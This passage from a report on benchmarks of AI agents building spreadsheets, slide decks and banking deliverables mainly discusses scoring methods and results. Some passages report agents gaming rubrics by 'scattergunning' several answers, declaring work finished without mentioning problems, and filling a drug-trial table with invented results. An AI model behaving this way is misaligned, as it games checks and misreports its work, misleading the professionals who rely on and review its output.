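That score leaves 30 failures, and GPT for Work calls 19 of them debatable. One question required a percentage with two decimals but gave a whole number as its example. Another required deleting blank rows without specifying whether a row with only its first column empty counted as blank. These two complaints seem fair, though GPT for Work, as the vendor, has an obvious motive to blame the questions. If it is right about all 19, its agent clearly failed only 11 of the 400 questions, and the subset is close to saturation,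 the point at which a test can no longer separate the leading models.

SpreadsheetBench tasks are small. By Yen and colleagues' count, the median reference solution has about 100 cells and ten functions, compared with 2,600 cells and 933 functions in MBABench. A high score shows that a model can solve the kind of spreadsheet problem people post on forums, but not that it can build a company valuation.

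Its successor, SpreadsheetBench 2, uses business workbooks with an average of 11.8 sheets. Except on chart tasks, an agent passes only if it gets every required cell right and changes no others. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 34.89%. It scored 62.5% on charts and 34% on financial modelling, but only 12% on debugging, which requires finding and repairing the errors in an existing workbook. The marking is harsh, since a debugging task needs hundreds of cell edits on average and one mistake fails it. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on an agent alone to check a workbook. Opus 4.6 is now several versions old, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

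OpenAI has an internal test of spreadsheet tasks that a junior investment banking analyst might do. The mean score rose by 19 points between December 2025 and March 2026, from 68.4% for GPT-5.2 to 79.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 87.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.2 on this test, but both scored 70.9% on GDPval, so an overall score can stay the same while one kind of work improves.

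OpenAI reported these figures for its own products, on tasks that outsiders can't inspect, and gives no score for human analysts. Scores also depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.4, scored 64.5% on Vals AI's benchmark of similar work, which uses different tasks and marking. GPT-5.4's 87.3% therefore can't be read as the share of a junior banker's modelling that it could do.

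In the Vals AI results, the gains between successive Claude Opus models shrank. Opus 4.7 scored 63.7%, Opus 4.8 69.4%, Opus 5 73.6% and Opus 5.5 75.9%. The leader in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 76.7% and took about half an hour per task, while Vals AI expects a human expert to take at least five hours.

### Harder tasks

Yen and colleagues took MBABench's tasks from two financial modelling competitions and a training course for bankers. In one task, the agent receives a PDF about the takeover of a fictional company called Macrohard. It has to build a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement, then calculate the investor's return over ten years. An AI model grades the work on accuracy, formulas and format, and combines the marks into a score out of 100.

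The researchers also rated each task's difficulty on a six-level scale. Someone without deep financial expertise can generally do a level 2 task, while a recent graduate would need help from an experienced modeller to do a level 4 task. The best agent scored 92.4 at level 2 and 72.6 at level 4. MBABench has few tasks above level 4, so it barely measures how well agents do the work that experienced modellers find hard.

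MBABench-2.0 was partly an attempt to fill that gap. Its 101 tasks cover 16 types of model, from debt schedules to personal finance calculators, and the longest would take a human modeller about 33 hours. Poeltl and colleagues rate 30 tasks Medium-Hard (level 4) and 20 Hard (level 5). The best agent got every final answer right on 59% of the tasks rated Medium or above, and on 45% of the Hard ones. The 45% figure has a standard error of about 11 points, because it comes from one attempt at each of only 20 tasks, so the size of the decline with difficulty is less certain than the decline itself.

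Long chains of calculation are one likely reason for the decline. Nearly all the agents that Vals AI tested did best at summarising company data and worst at valuing companies from their future cash flows or modelling buyouts financed with debt. An error in a valuation carries through every later step, whereas an error in a summary tends to stay in one place.

### The same model in different harnesses

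Both versions of MBABench tested the same model in several harnesses. In the first version, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did substantially better in their makers' commercial products than in a simple harness written by the researchers. In MBABench-2.0, pass rates differed sharply even between two products from the same company, such as Claude Code and Claude for Excel, both running Fable 5.1. But the share of tasks with correct final answers stayed much the same across the commercial harnesses, so the choice among them mainly affected how well the agent built and documented the workbook.

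The add-ins that run inside Excel produced some of the weaker workbooks. In the first version, they often typed in values that should have been formulas. In the second, they tended to leave out details that help a reviewer, such as names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes on formulas. Outsiders can't say exactly why, because the companies don't publish how these products work.

In a more controlled comparison, Microsoft researchers removed formulas, charts, pivot tables or colour rules from finished workbooks and had models recreate them from a written request (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Back to the Future*). Each model worked in the same loop of writing code, seeing the result and correcting it, and only the interface to the spreadsheet changed. The table shows strict scores on the least detailed version of 150 tasks. Office.js is Microsoft's programming interface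 for Office add-ins, and VBA is Excel's built-in macro language.

| Model | Python (openpyxl) | Office.js | VBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 22.0% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 19.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 14.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 22.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored nearly twice as high in VBA as in Python. GPT-5.4 ranked last of the four models in VBA and first in Python, though its lead in Python was small enough to be due to chance. Testing these models through only one interface could have led to the wrong conclusion about which was better at spreadsheets.

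### Why mean scores bunch together

The top thirteen models on Vals AI's leaderboard are within 5.4 points of one another. On MBABench-2.0, raising Fable 5.1 from its lowest to its highest effort setting moved its mean score only from 86.9 to 90.1.

This is partly because rubrics award many points for no work. On MBABench-2.0, an unchanged input file earns about 50 points. On GDP.xlsx, a blank answer would meet about a third of all criteria, because many of them only forbid a particular error or apply only if the answer mentions a certain item.

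To pass MBABench-2.0, a workbook must get every final answer right, although final answers carry only about a tenth of the points in the mean score. It can fail at most one other criterion in the most important group, two in the next, three in the third and two in the least important. Most agents with similar mean scores do well on the same easy items, such as labels and layout, but they differ on the few items that decide a pass, so their pass rates range from zero to 16%.

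Vals AI's two marking methods show the effect on a larger scale. When agents build a workbook from scratch, a rubric gives partial credit, and Fable 5.1 scores 72.6% to Grok 4.5's 67.3%. When they fill in a template, every cell has to match the reference, and the scores are 80.8% and 38.3%. A reader who saw only the first pair of scores would think the models were nearly equal. But the template changes the task as well as the marking, so partial credit may not fully explain why the first gap is smaller.

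### The arithmetic of a strict pass rate

GDP.xlsx has the strictest pass rule of these tests, because an answer fails if it misses any criterion. Its 70 requests come from 13 fields, including construction, healthcare and insurance, and the largest workbooks have more than 300,000 filled cells. The agent replies in text, and Garre and colleagues ignore any file it makes. The test therefore measures how well a model reads a workbook but does not measure whether it can build one.

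In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 29.1%. The median of the 20 model configurations was 19.3%. With 70 tasks, the standard error on Gemini 4 Argon's score could be as much as 5.8 points, so its lead over the next two models is not certain. The improvement from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon is much clearer, at 28 points, which puts the older model at about 10%.

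A pass rate of 38% sounds like failure, but it is compatible with getting most details right. The rubrics have 791 criteria, or about 11.3 per task. Repeating the earlier calculation with a 92% chance of meeting each criterion gives

0.92¹¹·³ ≈ 0.39.

So a model that got 92% of the details right would pass about 39% of the tasks, close to the leader's score. A model with the median score of 19.3% would get about 86% of the details right. Getting six percentage points more of the details right would therefore double the pass rate.

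As before, this assumes that errors are independent, which real ones are not. In the data-dictionary task described earlier, GPT-6 Astra left out five codes and so failed two criteria, one requiring all the codes and the other requiring the right value for each. If errors clustered completely, a model could fail every criterion on 8% of tasks and none on the rest, which would make its mean score and pass rate both 92%. If it instead made no more than one error per task, it would fail about 90% of tasks (0.08 × 11.3) and pass about 10%. A mean score of 92% is therefore compatible with any pass rate from about 10% to 92%.

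A strict pass rate also depends partly on how many criteria the requirements are split into. A model that meets each criterion 92% of the time would pass a three-item rubric 78% of the time and a thirty-item rubric 8% of the time, and GDP.xlsx contains rubrics of both lengths. Pass rates from two different tests therefore aren't comparable.

### Missing human scores

None of these results shows that professionals would do better under the same conditions. Garre and colleagues, Yen and colleagues, Vals AI and OpenAI report no scores for people, and Poeltl and colleagues chose not to measure any. Only Ma and colleagues compare models with people, and they use forum questions, which are much simpler than building a financial model.

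Some tests report how long the work takes instead. In *AIDABench*, a test of data analysis, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) say that even experts with AI tools need one to two hours per question. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the same figure as the time it took to write and check each reference answer. Neither description tells us how often an expert would answer correctly.

The GDP.xlsx reference solutions don't show how well a person would ordinarily do the tasks. Each task, including its rubric, went through three rounds of review, whereas the models had at most an hour per attempt and nobody to ask. An analyst opening the property workbook for the first time might also have overlooked the filter on the tab of break clauses. GDPval's graders did compare models' Excel files with professionals' files, but they did not mark both against a list of formula and link checks.

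A fair comparison would give several professionals the same GDP.xlsx workbooks, the same short requests and the same hour to work, then mark their answers with the same rubric. The best model's 38.3% pass rate would be far below human level if the professionals passed 80% of the tasks, but about equal to it if they passed 35%. Nobody has published results from such a test, so for now the models' pass rates are better evidence of how much checking an AI-built workbook needs than of whether a person would have built a better one.

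## Checking a slide deck

A slide deck is harder to check than a workbook formula, which either points to the right cell or doesn't. Some faults in a deck are just as clear, such as a wrong number or a title that runs off the page, but much of what makes a deck good has no single right answer. Two good analysts turning the same 34-page report into 16 slides would each have to leave most of it out, and they would leave out different things. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *UniPPTBench*, a test of slide-making systems, point out that the same source material can yield many equally valid decks. A grader can look up the facts, but has to judge the argument, the choice of content, the layout and the fit with a company's template.

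### Six checks

The reviewer first turns every slide into an image, ideally in the program that the audience will use, and looks at each one. Agents often build decks by writing code, and code that runs without an error can still produce an unreadable slide. *Talk to Your Slides* (2025) describes an agent that edits a deck's underlying data without looking at the slides, for example to translate 50 lecture slides from Korean to English. The researchers acknowledge that such an agent can't fully handle text that no longer fits its box.

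The images show whether text is cut off, elements overlap, type is too small or a slide is nearly empty. In *PresentBench*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge make about 17 such visual checks on each deck. Google's NotebookLM, the best of eight systems, passed 62.8% of them, and six of the other seven passed fewer than half.

The next step is to trace each number to its source, because a required figure can be present but wrong. NotebookLM's decks covered 67.8% of the required content, but only 56.0% of the required content was both present and correct. The judge also checked each slide for details that the source material contradicted or didn't support, and found none in only about 45% of NotebookLM's slides.

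The reviewer then clicks on the charts and text to see whether they can be edited. A picture of a chart can look the same as a real one, but its numbers can't be changed in PowerPoint. Most automatic tests would miss this because they convert the deck to a PDF or images before scoring it, and they may reward the wrong format. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, compared slides written as web pages with slides built through a Python library for PowerPoint. One small model, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 70.5 with web pages and 59.6 with Python, though a second model scored about the same with both. The researchers chose web pages for all their later work, which makes sense for the score but not for a colleague who needs to edit the deck in PowerPoint. A few tests do consider editing, such as *PPTBench* (2026),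 which has models rebuild pictures as structured, editable slides.

After that, the reviewer reads only the titles, in order. If most of them name a topic, like "Revenue overview", instead of making a point, like "Revenue fell because two clients left", the deck usually has no argument. Zhao and colleagues found that systems working from several documents tended to summarise each one separately instead of combining them, a fault that often shows in the titles. The right argument also depends on the audience. *X+Slides* (2026) generates separate decks for specialists, learners and decision makers, and measures how much of the information each audience needs is conveyed by the slides.

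The last check compares the deck's colours, fonts and layouts with the house template. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has an AI judge do this from images of the slides. But it gives twice as much weight to a simpler check that every slide has a number, a layout and at least one element. That check uses the system's own description of the deck rather than the deck itself.

### When GPT-5 looked at its own slides

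Anyone who opens the file can see many of these faults, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 inspected images of its GDPval deliverables in only 15% of runs. Egregious formatting errors appeared in 86% of its PowerPoint files, and stray black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

The researchers wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to render its files as images and check the layout, check that the content was correct, avoid unusual characters and keep the text short. GPT-5 then inspected its files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell from 86% to 64%. The same prompt produced the five-point rise in GPT-5's win rate across all file types mentioned earlier.

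The prompt didn't retrain GPT-5, so the model could already find and repair some of these faults but usually didn't try. A model that checks its files without being told to will score higher even if it is no better at designing slides, so checking, like a better harness, can distort lead times.

With the new prompt, GPT-5 inspected nearly all its work, but almost two thirds of its PowerPoint files still had egregious errors, so it must often have missed the problem or failed to fix it. The prompt changed several things at once, and Patwardhan and colleagues credit inspection with only part of the improvement. The instruction to avoid unusual characters may have removed the black squares by itself.

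Newer systems have this step built in. *DeepPresenter* (2026), for instance, renders its slides as it works and revises them based on how they look. Good layout can't make up for poor planning, though. Removing the layout-debugging stage from *SlideLab* (2026), which makes slides from scientific papers, lowered its score from 0.70 to 0.58. Removing the planning stage instead lowered it to 0.51.

### What developers claim

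When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that human raters preferred the model's presentations 68.0% of the time over those made by GPT-5.2. OpenAI attributed this to stronger aesthetics, greater visual variety and more effective use of generated images. All three concern how the slides look, and a rater could notice them without checking the numbers. The result also doesn't show how either model compares with a professional, because raters only compared the two models with each other.

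In later launches, developers made broader claims with less evidence. In April, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at generating presentations, but gave no figure. The online publication Every found in its review that GPT-5.5 was still worse than Claude Opus 4.7 at PowerPoint. In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its best model for following existing templates and for producing well-laid-out slides with a structured narrative, but again gave no score for slides. According to the software company Box, Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5.1 is better at slides than Fable 5. Except for Every's review, these are all developers' claims about their own products, and none of the comparisons is with a person.

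OpenAI's customer story *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes tests by Model ML, a startup whose agents make editable decks for finance firms. Model ML's "professional-readiness" measure assesses whether a deck is ready for substantive review, a lower standard than being ready for a client.

| Model | Produced a PowerPoint file | Ready for review | Visual quality |
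|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 17.3% | 75.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 26.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 82% | 32.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 43.3% | 77.9% |

Opus 5 made the best-looking decks, but they were ready for a senior colleague to review much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. About half of that gap comes from runs in which Opus 5 produced no file. Among the decks it produced, about 35% were ready (26.7% of all runs ÷ the 76% that produced a file). The comparison may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI staff had helped Model ML refine its agent's instructions. Even so, more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's decks weren't ready.

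### Two research tests

Early research tests covered single slides. *AutoPresent* (2025), for example, drew 585 test examples from 310 existing decks. By 2026, researchers were grading whole decks.

PresentBench has 238 tasks based on conference papers, textbooks, company reports, talks and brochures. Each comes with source material averaging 34 pages and an instruction that sets the audience, the required sections and a range for the number of slides. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, answers about 54 yes-or-no questions per deck, plus one per slide about unsupported details. The final score is the average of the scores in five areas: basic presentation, visual design, completeness, correctness and fidelity to the source.

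NotebookLM led with 62.5 when Chen and colleagues published the test in March 2026. The best score since then is 82.8, which the Peking University and Alibaba team reported in October for Qwen-3.8-Max, one of Alibaba's own models. The 20-point rise is not due to better models alone, because the October team also used a different harness and wrote the slides as web pages. With that setup, even the small Qwen-3.6-27B beat NotebookLM's score before any extra training.

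The same team also trained Qwen-3.6-27B on tasks modelled on PresentBench. The most successful mix of training data raised the model's PresentBench score by 7.5 points but lowered its score on GDPval's slide tasks by 0.9. Another mix raised both scores, so this training can improve slide-making more generally, but a higher PresentBench score alone doesn't prove that it has.

To see whether the scores match human opinion, Chen and colleagues had people rank decks by five systems on 24 tasks. They compared these rankings with the test's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. For five decks it is

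ρ = 1 − Σ*d*² / 20,

where *d* is the difference between a deck's positions in the two rankings. Swapping first and third place gives 1 − (4 + 4)/20 = 0.6. PresentBench's average correlation with the human rankings was 0.532, compared with 0.664 between the human raters themselves.

Leaving out the fidelity score would have raised the test's correlation with the raters' rankings to 0.673, slightly above the human figure. But Chen and colleagues were right to keep the score, because the raters typically took about three minutes to rank five decks and could hardly have checked them against 34 pages of sources.

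UniPPTBench covers 126 tasks with four kinds of starting material. Gemini 3 Flash scores each deck out of ten on five general qualities, such as visual consistency, and usually on two or three more that depend on the starting material. The best systems in May 2026 were NotebookLM and Manus, a commercial agent. To check the scoring, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash score some decks written by people.

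| Starting material | Best system | Its score | Human-written decks | Correlation with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | Manus | 9.40 | 8.30 | 0.52 |
| One long document | Manus | 9.04 | 9.34 | 0.72 |
| Document with charts and figures | NotebookLM | 9.02 | 8.64 | 0.92 |
| Several documents | Manus | 8.16 | 8.66 | 0.89 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current systems fall well short of human-made presentations, but on these averages the best system beats the human decks in two of the four settings. Its largest lead is on vague prompts, where the scores agree least with human opinion. For those prompts, people ranked NotebookLM above Manus and put Kimi fourth of eight, although Kimi had the lowest score.

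The averages also obscure the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion. On long documents, Manus scored only 0.3 points below the human decks overall, but it scored 6.26 for faithfulness to the source, while the human decks scored 10. Faithfulness is one of seven equally weighted scores, so high scores for appearance and coverage can almost offset a low score for distorting many facts.

### Editing an existing deck

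Office workers often start from last quarter's deck instead of a blank one. *PPTArena* (2025) tests agents on editing real decks. It gives the example of making a subtitle 18 points and aligning two logos, which can require changes on several slides.

Edits are easier to grade than new decks because most of the file should stay the same. *EditPPT* (2026) introduces 183 editing tasks on 28 human-made decks, with labels showing which shapes should change and which should not. Fixed rules can use these labels to catch most unrequested changes, such as a moved logo on a slide the user didn't mention. The researchers also built an agent that can use only predefined editing tools and that corrects or reverses failed edits. The agent, running on an open model with 27 billion parameters, came close to Claude Code with Sonnet 5 on task success and preserved more of the original deck.

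### Few comparisons with professionals' decks

GDPval is the main test in which graders compare AI slide decks directly with professionals' work. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on its PowerPoint files. The Alibaba team reused GDPval's slide tasks but had an AI judge mark the decks against a rubric. Qwen-3.8-Max's 82.8 on those tasks is therefore a rubric score, though it could easily be mistaken for a win rate against professionals.

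Other tests use human decks in more limited ways. Zhao and colleagues didn't include theirs when human raters ranked the decks, so the raters never compared a person's deck with a system's. Microsoft Copilot generated AppSci-Bench's reference decks, and people then edited them. In *SLIDEFORGE* (2026), participants saw single slides and guessed whether a person or an AI had made them. They classed 77.4% of the slides by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 as AI-made, a much higher rate than for the human originals, though a slide that looks AI-made can still be good.

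A favourable comparison with professionals can also mislead. In June 2023, Fortune reported a survey in which investors and business owners were 73% more likely to find GPT-4's pitch decks convincing than those by marketing professionals. Yet GPT-4o, a later model, lost the great majority of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that a persuasive pitch doesn't prove a model can do professional-level work in general.

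It is therefore unclear whether a professional would score above or below 82.8 on PresentBench. Chen and colleagues could partly answer this with fairly little work by scoring slides made by people. They favoured sources that came with such slides, but used only the source material. The slides would unfairly lose points for missing sections that only the test's instructions require, but the judge could still mark their layout and look for unsupported details. That would show whether it is unusual for more than half of a deck's slides to contain such a detail, or whether people presenting their own work also add things that aren't in the paper.

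## Testing agents in office software and on long assignments

Most of the agents described so far built their workbooks and slide decks by writing code. Office workers use Excel and PowerPoint with a mouse and keyboard, and some company software can't be operated any other way. The best models of late 2026 can work this way almost without error on short tasks. They do much worse when an assignment comes with hundreds of files, records contradict one another, or a mistake in one step causes errors in the next.

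### Operating Excel, Word and PowerPoint

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes a test of 52 office tasks. For each one, the agent receives a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder to edit in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It sees only screenshots and can click, type and scroll, but it can't open the files directly or read the page's underlying text. In a simple example, a table of office supplies lacks its total for June, so the agent clicks the empty cell, types 200 and saves. A program then checks the saved file item by item and gives partial credit.

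GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a mean score of 98%. Opus 5.5 lost points on only two of the 52 tasks, both of which required it to follow a drawn line, so it must have earned about half the points on those two. Artificial Analysis had planned to use the tasks as a benchmark. It tried to make them harder, for example by removing shortcuts, but found no fair version that separated the top models by how well they used the browser. It therefore seems reasonable to call short edits with a clear brief solved.

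The few remaining errors came mostly from misreading the screen. Artificial Analysis audited seven models and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points to reading errors. Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misread numbers are harder for a reviewer to notice than missed clicks, which may leave an obvious gap in the file.

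The agents rarely warned of a problem either. The prompt told them to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done without mentioning any limits. Most of these attempts probably came from weaker models, since the leaders lost so few points. Even so, an agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that the file is right. Running the task again is only a partial safeguard, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

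When Artificial Analysis took away the browser and let the models run code on the same files, the top models scored two or three points higher and cost much less. The cost per attempt fell from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus 5.5 and from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra. There is little reason to make an agent use the menus if it can work on the files directly.

The extra cost of using the browser grows with the length of the task. Artificial Analysis also built 25 longer tasks from the banking scenario in AA-Briefcase, another of its evaluations. These have a median of ten source files and allow 350 to 900 turns, compared with 108 to 170 for a main task. Using code instead of the browser cut Terra's costs by roughly half on the main tasks and by about 80% on the banking tasks. For a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, it cut costs on the banking tasks by about 90%.

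Long computer tasks are also harder to get right. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 computer workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, according to *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). On a subset that runs offline, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Even with partial credit, both scores are far below the 98% on short office tasks.

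### Working inside a project's files

Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) write in *Introducing APEX-Agents* that professionals work from information that is messy, incomplete and scattered among documents and chats. Their company, Mercor, built APEX-Agents to test whether agents can work under those conditions. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers each spent five to ten days on a project, taking roles such as partner and analyst, with one member playing the customer. In one project, consultants planned a five-year international expansion for a company called PureLife Wellness. The teams sent emails, did research and revised their spreadsheets and slides, and everything they left behind became a "world" for agents to work in.

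The original test has 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each. Its 480 tasks are split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one of the shorter tasks, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share in a particular set of annual accounts. The calculation is a single division, so most of the work is finding the right two numbers in the project's files.

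Of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, 422 require only a message and 58 require the agent to create or edit a file, so the benchmark mainly tests research and analysis. Scores were lower on the file tasks, by 4.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.2 points for GPT-5.2.

Each APEX-Agents task has one to ten criteria, about four on average, and the agent must meet all of them. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the best strict pass rate at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 18.4% each. GPT-5.2 was already past parity on GDPval, but GDPval supplies the relevant files with each task, so a model can do well there without being able to navigate a project. Selection also partly explains the low scores on APEX-Agents, because the experts tried out their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them.

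Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task, which makes it possible to separate hard tasks from bad luck. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash had a 24% chance of passing on every attempt at every task. It would then pass at least once in eight attempts on

1 − 0.76⁸ ≈ 89%

of tasks, and would pass all eight attempts on almost none. In fact, it passed at least once on 36.7% of tasks and every time on 13.4%. So it could do about 13% of the tasks dependably and another 23% some of the time, and it failed the remaining 63% on all eight attempts. An employer who simply reran the agent after each failure would have gained much less than the first calculation suggests.

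The researchers had professionals who hadn't worked on the tasks do 96 of them from scratch. The tasks took them 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours the experts had estimated. The exercise exposed minor problems in about a tenth of the tasks, which the researchers fixed, but it didn't produce a human pass rate.

It is also unclear how much of a job these tasks make up. In a survey, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers estimated that they spent 47% of their time on core activities. Meetings, messages, administration and learning took up much of the rest.

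### From 24% to 75%

By July 2026, some models were scoring higher without doing better work, by giving several different answers to the same task. The rubrics checked only whether the right information was included, so an agent could pass if one of its answers was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". They point out that a banker valuing a buyout would normally choose between the mean and the median of a set of figures, and would not hand in a separate version of the financial model for each.

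Version 1.1, released in September, gives no credit for a hedged answer when the files support only one answer. The team kept 80 tasks per profession and audited them three times to ensure each had one correct answer. Where a task had been ambiguous, they added the missing preference to the project's files, such as in an email, and told agents in general terms that the files might contain such information. They also replaced the model judge and added missing software packages. According to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026), agents now get 100 turns and three hours per task, whereas the original test allowed 250 steps.

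Claude Fable 5.1 led when version 1.1 was released, with a strict pass rate of 68.6%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 73.5%. Both scores have a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so their order is uncertain.

The rise from 24% to 75.5% in eight months spans two versions of the test, so it doesn't measure progress alone. Mercor has published banking scores for Claude Fable 5 on both versions, which allows a rough comparison. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which ranks models by mean score, gives it 53.2% on the original tasks. *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* gives it a mean score of 69.3% on the revised tasks. The settings may have differed a little, but most of the 16-point difference probably comes from the new tasks, tools and grading.

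The models also improved. On the original version, the highest overall mean score at launch was 39.5%, and the best models later reached 68% in law, 67% in consulting and 56% in banking. Clearer tasks are also a fairer test, so the 24% score may have understated what the January models could do.

The same agent can pass a task in one run of the revised test and fail it in the next, partly because it doesn't always look for the information it needs. Bennett and colleagues found that models sometimes searched the project's messages and worked out the missing preference, but didn't look at all on another attempt. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3% of tasks.

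### A junior banker's assignment

APEX-Agents includes banking tasks, but they take a professional only 1.36 hours on average, and about five in six need no file. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) argue that these tasks leave out most of what junior bankers do. Most of these researchers work for Handshake AI, which competes with Mercor, the maker of APEX-Agents, to supply experts to AI laboratories, so they have a commercial reason to criticise the test. But the figures come from Mercor's own paper, and the criticism seems fair.

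Lau and colleagues consulted 502 current and former investment bankers from firms such as Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Evercore. Surveys of 322 bankers covered what junior bankers do and what help they would value, and another eight bankers gave hour-long interviews. The other 172 wrote the tasks, did them, and reviewed or graded work. These 172 had at least two years of banking experience, with an average of 3.4, and most were analysts or associates, the two most junior ranks. The Decoder's headline, *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, therefore overstates the number of graders.

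The bankers based each of the 100 tasks on a job they had done and worded the request much as a senior colleague would, with a few extra notes on the firm's conventions. A request might call for a valuation of a company, a pitch deck for a client or a financial model of a takeover. The agent can use the files in the deal's data room, a market data service and a database of company filings. It often has to return several files, such as a workbook and a deck, whose numbers must agree. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and the longest took 21.

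An average rubric has 150 criteria, each with a weight *w* of 1, 3, 5 or 10, depending on its importance. The score for a task is the weighted share that the agent meets,

score = 100 × Σ*wp* / Σ*w*,

where *p* is 1 if the agent meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. On this measure the best model, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria. As on MBABench-2.0, a high score can hide a mistake that ruins the whole file. If the weights in a rubric add up to 600, a wrong purchase price with a weight of 10 costs less than two points, although every result that depends on it is wrong. Lau and colleagues accordingly warn that even a file scoring above 95 may be unfit for a client.

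They therefore also counted the files that met every criterion with the highest weight. Bankers had confirmed that failing any of these criteria would make a file unacceptable to share with a client. GPT-5.4's files met this standard on 2% of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on none, and those of the other seven models on 1%.

In a separate exercise, bankers rated AI deliverables from 1 (unusable) to 5 (sendable as-is) without using the rubrics. None received a 5. Lau and colleagues describe this as 0% "client-ready", but the bankers were rating how close each file was to something they would send to their vice president or managing director, who would normally check the work before a client saw it. The deliverables therefore fell short of a lower standard than "client-ready" suggests.

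The next grade down, "needs light edits", is more informative about everyday use. Lau and colleagues found the rubric score that best matched a rating of 4 or 5 and used it as a pass mark. GPT-5.4 reached it on 16% of tasks, and in all three attempts on 13%. The Decoder reports that more than half of the bankers would use the AI's output as a starting point. Both findings can be true, because a draft that needs hours of repair may still be better than an empty workbook. The main results don't include ratings of bankers' own first drafts, which might also have needed edits before a boss passed them on.

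### How the banking files went wrong

One task was to model a possible purchase of the software company PagerDuty by Datadog. The workbook had to show whether the deal would raise or lower Datadog's earnings per share if it paid in cash, stock or a mixture. The agent, running GPT-5.4, did the calculations in Python and wrote the results into the workbook as fixed numbers. It had written a function for inserting Excel formulas but never used it. The workbook scored 22 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also tended to enter fixed numbers instead of formulas, although their files often looked promising at first.

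Other mistakes came from a poor understanding of finance. In another merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to the combined company's revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. Some files contained contradictions. One pitch deck listed a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next.

The agents also handled missing information badly. One agent was building a sheet on a company's bonds when four of its five downloads failed, each with an error message that gave instructions for listing the available files. The agent repeated a failing request four more times, then built the sheet from the one document it had. In another task, the user wanted a table of competing drugs with a source for each clinical trial. The agent searched for filings by the maker of one drug, found none, and filled the row with invented trial results, even though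 it had already written that it needed a firmer source than its own memory.

A careful reader could spot the contradictory revenue figures by reading only the deck. Finding the invented trial results requires checking the row against outside sources. Invented results are probably more dangerous, because the table looks complete.

The choice of harness made little difference in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 in three open-source harnesses, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. The harness mattered more on MBABench-2.0, but the differences there were in pass rates, while the scores here are means.

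Newer models have probably improved on these results, but it's hard to say by how much. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a single score, 76.1% for MiniMax M3, a Chinese model released after GPT-5.4. MiniMax ran the test itself in a different harness and used one of its own older models, M2.7, as the grader, so the figure isn't comparable with the GPT-5.4 result. Training on the published tasks could also inflate later scores. When Lau and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on 80 of the tasks, its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. They ask developers not to train on the tasks but can't prevent it.

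### People on the same tasks

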